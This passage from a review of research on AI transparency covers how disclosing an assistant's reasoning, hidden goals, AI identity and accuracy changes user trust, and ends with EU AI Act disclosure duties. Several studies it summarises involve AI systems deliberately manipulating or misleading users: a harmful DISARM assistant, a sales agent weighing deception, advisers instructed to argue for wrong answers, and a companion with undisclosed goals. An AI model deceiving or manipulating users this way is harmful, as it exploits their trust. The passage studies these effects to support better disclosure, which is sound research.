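In most versions, participants sometimes saw the AI's internal reasoning as it chose what to write, but in one version it stayed hidden. When participants saw the reasoning, they rated the AI as less truthful in most of the scenarios. They also rated it lower for expertise in the tougher of the two salary negotiations, where every gain for one side was a loss for the other. In the easier negotiation, however, they found the AI warmer and more adaptable when they could see its reasoning.

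In the laptop scenario, an AI model that scored the transcripts rated the sales agent as more truthful when its reasoning was visible, but customers rated it as less truthful. If both are right about what they saw, customers gave the agent lower ratings for considering misleading them, even though it then misled them less.

These results are suggestive at best. Each scenario had 58 participants split across five versions of the AI, so only about a dozen people per scenario used the version with hidden reasoning. Cohen and colleagues planned for 13 people per group to detect a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), but the standard formula for comparing two groups gives 64 per group. Their method also doesn't test individual effects for significance.

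The direction does fit the rest of the evidence. Cox and colleagues displayed "thinking" in which the assistant professed expertise or concern for the user, and this didn't lower the assistant's perceived competence. Cohen and colleagues displayed reasoning that could reveal a conflict of interest. Whether showing an assistant's reasoning raises or lowers trust should depend mostly on what the reasoning reveals.

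Some goals remain ambiguous even after people learn about them. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day over several weeks. Day's strategy at any time was either to keep digging into a subject or to get "bored" and change it. Day also kept a psychological profile of each person, along with goals such as understanding the roots of their guilt. The participants knew that Day was an AI, but they didn't know it had goals until the researchers showed them everything in an interview.

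One participant, who had felt pushed by Day's questions, decided that it had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another didn't care, and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. A third was pleased that Day had goals, because a companion without them would have been like "talking to a wet blanket", but he said he would rather not have known about them, since he would then look for "hooks" in every message.

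The interviews suggest one way that disclosing an assistant's purpose can make it seem less able without making it seem less well-meaning. During the chats, most participants thought that Day was adapting to them, but half of them became more critical of this after seeing its strategy. One had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", then realized that the topic-changing strategy never went deeper with anybody. The apparent tact was a standing instruction, which makes Day less perceptive than it had seemed but no less well-meaning.

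The loss was partial, though, as 16 of the 22 participants still credited Day with responding to them. Twelve wanted control over its behaviour, such as being able to tell it to stop probing on days when they were tired. Yun and colleagues recommend letting users look up an assistant's current strategy when they want to, instead of showing everyone everything. That would suit both the participant who wanted to plan her replies around Day's goals and the one who preferred not to know them.

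### When losing trust is the right response

The DISARM result shouldn't count against disclosure, because the assistant was trying to harm its users and an effective disclosure should have lowered their trust. If anything, trust fell too little. People who had seen the assistant's tactics flagged reply by reply still rated its intentions at 3.5 out of 7, close to neutral. The lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness were also reasonable, because advice that steers people towards harm is bad advice. Only the lower rating for "capable" is debatable, and it matters little when the user's best course is to stop using the assistant.

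The campaign chatbot is a harder case because it argued for policies from both left and right, and people who resisted it were not necessarily better informed than people who changed their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the purpose notice reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, though some of this uniformity arises because their method pulls the estimate for each policy towards the average. People who saw the notice seem to have discounted whatever the chatbot argued. If a health department disclosed that its chatbot was meant to encourage vaccination, people would presumably discount its arguments too and think less of the campaign, a drawback Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. They also fact-checked the chatbot's claims, so they could test whether the notice made people especially resistant to inaccurate arguments, which would mean it improved their judgement as well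 as making them harder to persuade.

There is reason to expect disclosure to raise trust in the abilities of an assistant whose purpose really is to help. Suppose a user thinks one assistant in five has a hidden agenda, and would rate an assistant's ability at 5 if it had none and at 4 if it did. Before any disclosure, the user rates every assistant at 4.8 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4). Truthful disclosures raise the rating to 5 for assistants without a hidden agenda and lower it to 4 for the rest. If one in five is the true share, the average stays at 4.8. It falls only if users had underestimated how many assistants have hidden agendas. A user who had guessed one in twenty would start at 4.95, and the drop to 4.8 would correct that mistake.

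The calculation holds only if users believe the disclosure. A notice that an assistant is only trying to help is little evidence if a manipulative assistant could display it too, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The calculation also assumes that mentioning motives doesn't arouse suspicion. A shopper who has never wondered whom an assistant works for may start to wonder when told that it works for them. The caring chatbot shows the opposite risk, that people may overrate an assistant's ability because they have been told it means well.

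None of these experiments measured how a truthful notice about an everyday assistant's helpful purpose changes people's view of its ability. Such a test would need honest and manipulative assistants, each with and without a notice, and separate questions about good will and ability. It should also include mistaken warnings. DISARM took its flags from the assistant's own plan for each reply, which an outside company would not have. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them. A warning system working from the text alone would sometimes flag an honest assistant as manipulative, and users would have no reason to think the warning was wrong.

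## Telling people that AI is involved

People who open an AI assistant's app know that they are using an AI, but people who answer a phone call, read a news article or get an email from a colleague may not know that AI was involved until someone tells them. Most of the evidence that transparency lowers trust comes from experiments on this kind of identity disclosure, which some laws now require. Researchers call the problem the "transparency dilemma", because people say they want to know about AI but trust less once they know. However, these experiments mostly measured trust in a seller, a colleague or a newspaper, and few measured how capable people thought the AI was.

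### A sales call from a machine

The largest fall comes from a field experiment that predates today's assistants. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. The calls came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the start, later or not at all.

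A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Its perceived ability fell, although the same chatbot had matched good human sellers when customers didn't know what it was. But the customers also cut the calls short, so they heard less of the information it could give. Selling well is also different from giving sound financial advice, and a customer who buys less from a cold caller isn't necessarily worse off.

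The calls were highly structured, and few people in 2019 had used a chatbot that could hold a real conversation. The loss was smaller among customers with prior experience of AI, and when the disclosure came late in the call. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. In a field experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform, disclosing the chatbot's identity cut response rates by about 11%. A driver has more reason to listen to a call about freight than a customer has to listen to a sales pitch, so this doesn't show that the loss has shrunk over time.

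### Trust in the person who used AI

The work people now cite most often for the transparency dilemma is about people who admit to using AI. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor graded with AI, 18% when investors learned that a firm used it in advertisements, and 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer used it. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI only proofread the work or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the fall.

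Here, people lose trust in the professor, the firm and the designer. A student could believe that the AI grades more accurately than the professor and still think less of the professor for handing the job over.

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is legitimacy, the sense that an action is proper in its setting. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into typicality (whether the behaviour is normal), commitment (whether the person is putting in effort) and authenticity (whether the work reflects the person's own judgement). They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started screening job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns, for example that she was "taking the easy route". The other 54, about 42%, saw nothing inappropriate.

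The researchers then had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and reading the managing director's letter dismissing a coworker. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted the director less (*d* = 0.46, margin of error about 0.4). They also rated the director lower for typicality, commitment and authenticity. The results fit a sequence in which AI use first seems abnormal, then lazy and insincere, and finally untrustworthy, but the researchers measured these judgements without varying them separately, so they could not establish the order. Anyone offended by the letter would probably rate the director lower on everything. People also especially want a human to have written a dismissal.

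Schilke and Reimann did not include competence as a separate step in this chain because AI use could make someone seem more capable, because they have a powerful tool, or less capable, if they seem to depend on it. One result suggests that learning someone used AI can lower readers' opinion of the person without changing their opinion of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of the text equally, but thought writers labelled as using AI were less qualified and had made less effort.

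Trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it. This comparison helps to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of being open about it. People who hear no disclosure assume a human did the work, so the basic experiments compare work believed to be human with work known to involve AI. When the AI use is exposed, people learn the same fact about the work, but also that the person kept it quiet. The loss of trust after disclosure therefore seems to be mostly a reaction to the use of AI.

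People who care only about being trusted may still do better by not disclosing their use of AI if they are unlikely to be exposed. They should disclose it when the chance of exposure is greater than the trust lost by disclosing divided by the trust lost by being exposed. If disclosing lowers trust by 18% and being exposed lowers it by 30% (an invented figure), the chance of exposure would have to be above 60%. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that if disclosure is compulsory, it needs strict enforcement, or honest people will lose trust while others avoid that loss.

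### How much detail a label gives

A label can give a bare statement or list what the AI did. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared the two in a laboratory study of news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Of 40 participants, the researchers excluded six who had missed or not read a label despite being asked to read it. The remaining 34 read four unlabelled articles, then eight more, with one-line labels for 16 readers and detailed labels for 18. (The group sizes follow from the published subscription rates.)

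A typical one-line label said that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The detailed version listed the stages that used AI, said that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Readers rated each article for fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see an article's source. After each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

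| | No label | One line | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with detailed labels. Subscriptions also fell under detailed labels, but the fall just missed significance overall (p = 0.059). It was significant for articles written largely by AI, where 4 of 18 readers would subscribe.

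Readers explaining why they checked sources mentioned interest in the topic (22 people) more often than trust (19), so the increase in source-checking may not be a sign of distrust. The increase may also be partly due to the experiment's design. The unlabelled session always came first, and readers believed their tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save them for the labelled session. Eight people said they had spent a token because it was the last article.

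Comparing the detailed labels with the short ones avoids this problem, because readers saw both in the later sessions. Detail made little difference to source-checking (42% against 46%), but trust in lifestyle articles was still significantly lower with detailed labels. However, the detailed labels also revealed more AI involvement. For lightly edited articles, the short label mentioned an "extra layer" of editing just before publication, while the detailed one mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to learning how much the AI did, as Kizilcec's students may have reacted to what they saw in their classmates' raw marks.

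Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label can avoid the transparency dilemma, but their study of 16 readers is too small to establish that, and larger studies have found that short labels also lower trust. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which labelling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label therefore didn't help readers tell true stories from false ones.

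Most readers in Prajod's study (22) preferred the detailed label, even though it lowered trust more than the short one. Eleven preferred the short label, and 8 of them suggested making more detail available on request.

### Games with an AI delegate

Disclosure can also change what people do when money is at stake. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, a real person who kept the winnings. In the version with disclosure, the other player made two choices, one in case the person decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

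In the Stag Hunt, two players get 8 units each if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither cooperates, each gets 4. In the trust game, one player can send money to the other, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In the coordination game, both players name a planet and earn more if they name the same one.

| Choice | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner | What ChatGPT did |
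| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% | always cooperated |
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | often returned little |
| Name the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | rarely named it |

People became warier in all three games, but their wariness was justified in only two. ChatGPT was a poor partner when players had to send it money or try to pick the same planet. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, so everyone who held back earned 3 units less than they could have. Players with accurate expectations would have cooperated more with the AI than with a human.

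The games measure expected kindness more than perceived ability. The planet game comes closest to measuring perceived ability, since both players want to match and the difficulty is guessing what the other will name. But even in that game, people may have found ChatGPT strange without thinking it incapable.

The design may also have widened the gaps, because players answered for a human and an AI side by side, which encourages people to treat them differently. Players who did not know whether they faced a human or an AI expected others to use ChatGPT, but their choices were about as good for joint earnings as those of players who knew they faced a human. The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is far less capable than current ones. Dvorak and colleagues gave players no feedback between rounds, so the results don't show whether people would learn which of their doubts were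 justified.

### Does the penalty fade with familiarity?

If people distrust AI use because it is unusual, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes common. Schilke and Reimann predict this in their follow-up, reasoning that people won't question someone's effort or sincerity if the AI use no longer seems odd.

The evidence is mixed on whether people with more AI experience react less negatively when told that AI is involved. Prior experience with AI softened the reaction to the sales chatbot. But having used ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses in Dvorak's games, and Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI often. In *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment on replies to food-delivery complaints, people more familiar with generative AI were more critical. Participants thought the AI was competent in routine cases and reacted badly mainly when it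 expressed sympathy in emotional ones.

None of these comparisons follows the same people as they get used to AI. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways and may have seen more of AI's mistakes. A better test would be to repeat one of the early experiments with the same materials.

Recent studies still find large penalties when people are told that AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it, and several attempts to reduce the effect failed. According to *The authenticity penalty*, the project included 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and 14 of the experiments found a significant fall in ratings. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages.

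The penalty for creative writing came from perceived authenticity, so it may have little to do with skill. The same is true of emotional conversations. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Labelling it as AI reduced the closeness, but the AI could evidently still write the replies that produce it.

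Disclosure sometimes helps by ending speculation. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who had written research abstracts that carried no disclosure. In that study, disclosure ended the suspicion and increased trustworthiness. *Chatbots in Disguise* compared chatbots and human agents handling food-delivery complaints and found that satisfaction fell only among people who were not told which they were dealing with.

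### People who already know

These results fit together better if the effect of telling people they are dealing with an AI depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the probability that they are dealing with a human is *h*, and would think less of an AI by an amount *D*. Learning that it is an AI then lowers their opinion by *hD*. A customer who thinks a sales caller is human has an *h* near 1, so their opinion falls by nearly all of *D*. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign experiment, nearly everyone knew without being told. The average *h* was about 0.02, so even a *D* of 80% would lower opinions by less than 2% on average.

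The formula is only approximate. In Dvorak's games, players delegated about 41% of decisions to AI when the other player could not see whether they had. If the other players had allowed for the chance of delegation, their score on the researchers' index of choices that raise earnings should have dropped from 0.71 to about 0.68, but it stayed at 0.71. People seem to treat a partner who may have used AI like one who hasn't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research on a "Replicant Effect", in which the penalty appears when people believe that some of the content around them is AI-made and some is not. An assistant's chat window doesn't mix the two.

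The prediction fits the campaign experiment, where the AI notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. It also fits the results for the basic AI label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. The label's effects on perceptions of the chatbot, including trust in its performance, were all smaller than *d* = 0.08. Their study was large enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.15, so reminding users of something they already know probably has little or no effect on perceived ability.

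The identity penalty is therefore no good reason to expect that explaining an assistant's design will make it seem less able to people who have chosen to use it. It also can't explain the lower ratings in the peer-agent experiment, because both groups of students knew their partners were AI. When people already know they are using AI, any effect of telling them about its design has to come from what they learn about the design, as it did with the warning about flattery.

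Schilke and Reimann's mechanism could still apply in a different form. Users have their own idea of what is normal for an assistant. If they learn that one argues because it was instructed to, it may seem odd to them or its objections insincere, just as a letter drafted by ChatGPT does. They could then trust it less because its behaviour seems unusual or scripted, even if they already knew it was an AI. To test for this, researchers would have to make sure all users know from the start that they are using an AI, and vary what they learn about its design.

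## Telling users how accurate a system is

People who open an assistant's app already know it is an AI, so they learn nothing from a notice that it is one, but hardly any of them know how often it is right. An honest accuracy disclosure should lower their trust in a system they had overrated. That drop in trust is not a reason to object to the disclosure, unless the disclosure also lowers trust in good systems.

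To check this, researchers can give the same kind of disclosure to users of a poor system and a good one. If people start out overrating the poor system, their trust in it should fall, while trust in the good one should hold or rise. A disclosure that lowers trust in both equally has only discouraged people, like the "AI-generated" label that made readers doubt true and false news stories alike. Researchers need to measure the difference between the two changes, because a significant fall for the poor system and a non-significant one for the good system could still be about the same size.

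The idea of setting expectations before people first use an AI product goes back to *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik and colleagues, 2019), which studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right half the time. Preparing people for its mistakes, for example by showing its accuracy in advance, made them more willing to accept it. The study also compared two versions that were both 50% accurate, one that raised many false alarms and one that missed many requests. People judged their accuracy very differently, so a single percentage leaves out something users care about. Making people more willing to accept a system that is wrong half the time also doesn't necessarily benefit them, even if it helps the product.

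### A lie detector of three qualities

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared good and poor systems directly. In the study, 545 Americans each read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. For each transcript, participants picked the contestant they thought was honest. They then saw an AI's picks and could switch to them. They received a $3 bonus if one of their final answers, chosen at random, was right.

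The picks came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the 132 transcripts the researchers gave it. They selected transcripts to create advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. Half the participants learned their adviser's score before deciding whether to switch.

| | AI right on 20% | AI right on 40% | AI right on 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer, score hidden | 22% | 24% | 25% |
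| Switched to the AI's answer, score shown | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Own accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Final accuracy, score hidden | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Final accuracy, score shown | 25% | 44% | 46% |

When the score was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally, and on average they expected each to get three out of five. Showing the score significantly reduced switching for the two worse advisers, but not for the best one, which was as good as people had expected.

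Switching fell by 8 points for the worst adviser and 2 points for the best, which is the pattern a calibrating disclosure should produce. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the separate significance tests suggest, because the 6-point difference between the two drops has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if each participant's five decisions are treated as independent.

The benefit of telling users the worst adviser's score is also doubtful. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that people who didn't know the score lost five percentage points of accuracy after consulting the adviser, while people who knew it lost nothing. But the two groups ended with nearly the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. The informed group had done worse before seeing any AI answers, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

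People who knew that the best adviser was right on 60% of the transcripts gave the right final answer on 46%, although they could have scored 60% by copying it every time. On their own they had been right 37% of the time, but their average confidence in their answers was about 60%. Someone who believes they are right 60% of the time would see no reason to defer to a tool with the same score. Telling these participants how accurate their own first guesses were might have helped them more.

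### A market with hidden defects

Users often choose between several AI products without knowing which ones are good. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a defective car. In George Akerlof's account, buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and the price falls again.

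Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated the buyers' side of such a market. Prices and the mix of products stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether good sellers would leave. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

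Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, which is far worse than tossing a coin. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants didn't know how many. There were three levels of disclosure:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label of about 65% or 90%. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the lemons, like products that do well on a benchmark and badly in real use.
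- With full disclosure, a second label showed the quality of each system's training data, which exposed the remaining lemons. The researchers tested this only with nine lemons.

The mix of systems in each pool determines the values in the middle columns below. The last column combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure.

| Lemons out of ten | Expected accuracy of a random system | Expected accuracy of a system labelled 90% | Decisions people delegated |
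| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier studies, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, a typical participant should always have delegated with three lemons, delegated with six only if the labels were visible, and never delegated with nine unless full disclosure revealed the good system. Participants adjusted in the right direction but much too little, using AI too rarely in the good market and too often in the bad one.

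Accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they did change which systems people chose. With three lemons, participants who saw the labels earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or a little over one extra correct answer. With six lemons, they earned 24 more. With nine, the gain was small and not significant. The researchers suggest that people found it harder to think through a market full of ambiguous labels. The labels were also less informative in that market, because three of the four systems labelled 90% were lemons.

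Full disclosure raised delegation in the worst market from about a third of decisions to 57.7%. It also raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more correct answers. In this experiment, people with better information relied less on bad systems and more on good ones. This is the clearest sign that disclosing accuracy can increase reliance as well as reduce it, though participants did not rate how capable the systems seemed.

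But these people still made 42% of the decisions themselves, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons. The group had only 30 people, and with 10 cents at stake per answer, some may have preferred to do the task themselves.

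Participants could also compare the labels of ten systems side by side, so a poor score led them to choose a better system. A notice in a chat window doesn't offer that comparison. When an app has only one assistant, users who see a poor score can only rely on their own judgement or leave the app.

### What experience corrects

Accuracy labels would matter less if people could learn how reliable an assistant is by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer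 every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 50% of the time. The researchers hadn't told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI identified it correctly afterwards.

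Whether a bad record reduced this reliance depended on whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation:

| Final answers that matched the AI's | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: correct answers shown | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: correct answers not shown | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
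| Experiment 3: correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the final question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. In the first two experiments, it was one where their answer had been close to a guess, and about 40% would have changed their answer by chance alone. The third experiment also tests feedback better, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the correct answers.

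People who didn't see the correct answers had some idea which adviser was worse. In the second experiment, they rated how often the bad adviser was wrong at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the good one, but they followed both equally often.

Feedback corrected people's general opinion of the adviser, but it didn't help them recognise individual false answers. In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times then argued for a wrong answer, and 23 of 24 people accepted it. Its good record had made them easier to mislead. Feedback also didn't help people work out why an adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed the worst adviser to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making honest errors.

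Ordinary use is less dangerous than the experiments suggest, because the AI in them was trying to persuade people of wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. If an assistant is usually right and is trying to help, trusting it from the start will often serve users well. Still, the results show that people's early trust doesn't depend on evidence about the assistant they are using, and that conversation alone does little to change that trust.

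Feedback helped less in the lemons market. Participants found out after every decision whether it was right, but their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved over 30 rounds. The pool of systems changed each time, so they could learn about the market but not about any one system. People who use an assistant for years may be in between, since the assistant keeps its name while the developer replaces the model behind it.

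Accuracy figures should therefore be most useful where users rarely find out whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues give history, politics and personal relationships as examples. But a developer would also struggle to measure accuracy on many questions in these areas, because there are no agreed answers to check against.

### Too much trust and too little

Other recent experiments find that people trust AI both too much and too little. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content (2026)*, people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. When the AI was deceptive, they usually accepted its answers and their accuracy fell considerably, but their average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5. This contrast between accuracy and confidence was greatest among people who had not watched the video and so could not check the answers against it.

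*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people may trust an AI too little even when they know how accurate it has been. Participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they could have gained another 26 percentage points by always following it. Explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

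In the lie-detector and market experiments, people were also reluctant to use a system that was known to score well. Average acceptance rates can also be misleading, since someone who accepts half of an AI's answers may be accepting the wrong ones and rejecting the right ones.

Undertrust could become more common as models improve. Someone who learned to doubt AI because an older model invented references may keep doubting a newer model that seldom does. Published accuracy figures can also go out of date. GPT-4's 56% on the game-show transcripts described that model fairly, but using it to warn people about a stronger successor would put them off a tool that could help them. None of these experiments followed people's opinions from one model to the next, so how far public trust lags behind performance remains unknown.

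### When opinion changes and behaviour doesn't

A disclosure that corrects users' opinions will help them only if they also act differently. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they will. Participants decided whether to approve something before and after talking to an AI, and trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance on it. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04) and correlational, but it suggests that perceived ability matters more for reliance than perceived good will.

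*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found that showing users where an AI's answer may fail lowered their trust but did not detectably change their behaviour. Its interface splits each answer about a set of scientific papers into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The comparison interface only linked sentences to source passages.

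Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited two AI drafts, one with each interface. The drafts were a comparison of four papers on Mars exploration and a defence of one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants' trust in the AI averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail (*d* = 0.44, p = 0.015). Their reliance on it, measured by how much of the AI's draft remained after editing (1 means that nothing changed), averaged 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain.

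Time pressure is a likely reason, because participants could doubt the draft without having time to replace it. They had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half complained about the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

The measure could also have missed a useful change, because correcting one false number in a 300-word draft barely affects the score, while rewriting sound paragraphs for style affects it a lot. And 26 people are too few to rule out a moderate change in reliance. So the study shows that trust can fall without an obvious change in behaviour, but not that lower trust had no effect.

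The PaperTrail study also can't show that the lower trust was better calibrated, because everyone used the same AI model. PaperTrail marked omitted claims in red, but any short answer about four long papers must omit most of their claims. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the many red marks, which would have appeared beside a good summary too.

The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted human experts more than AI but turned to them less, because of social barriers to asking. One student said that AI was "my only option" when they were stuck at two in the morning. An accuracy notice probably wouldn't change that student's behaviour, since they would still have nobody else to ask at that hour.

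### General disclaimers

Most assistants show a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" instead of an accuracy figure. The warning is true of both accurate and inaccurate systems, so if it has any effect, it probably lowers trust in all of them equally.

A German experiment with 508 adults suggests that warning users about a chatbot's accuracy has little effect on their trust. Participants read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might suffer. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, which included its expertise, or the credibility of its information. Those who saw the disclaimer rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the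 minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

The sunscreen study's estimated falls in trustworthiness and credibility were about *d* = 0.14 and *d* = 0.12. The flattery warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered performance trust by a similar amount (*d* = 0.11), which was statistically significant because their study was five times as large. The two results are therefore compatible, and there may have been a fall too small for the sunscreen study to detect.

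More than half the participants failed a check on what they had been told about the chatbot's data, but excluding them made little difference to the results. The wording may have been too vague to act on. The chatbot's information was correct, so a large fall in trust would have been a bad result. Participants only gave opinions of someone else's conversation and did not have to decide whether to follow the advice.

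Jones and colleagues gave their participants a similar warning, telling them that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asking them to think critically. Every participant received this warning, so the experiments can't isolate its effect, but it was clearly not enough to prevent overreliance. Among people who never saw the correct answers, 89% in the second experiment and 48% in the third still ended up agreeing with an AI that had been wrong four times in a row.

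## Transparency duties in the European Union and the United States

Under EU and US state laws, the most common disclosure that companies must make to an assistant's users is that it is an AI. Companies give information about accuracy, testing and intended behaviour mainly to businesses and regulators, or publish it on web pages that few users have a reason to visit. This information can't directly change users' opinion of an assistant unless it reaches them.

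### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. Someone who chats with an assistant at home is neither. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the duties by a year or more. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

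| Duty | Who discloses | To whom | What | When and where | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | That it is an AI | In the interaction, at the latest when it starts | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone with a tool that reads the mark | That the content is AI-made | In the file or text, in machine-readable form | In force since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
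| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Viewers and readers | That a deepfake, or unreviewed text on a public matter, is AI-made | On the content, at first exposure | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Capabilities, accuracy and limits | In instructions supplied with the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 53 | Maker of a general-purpose model | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | Technical documentation | In documents, mostly unpublished | In force since 2 August 2025 |

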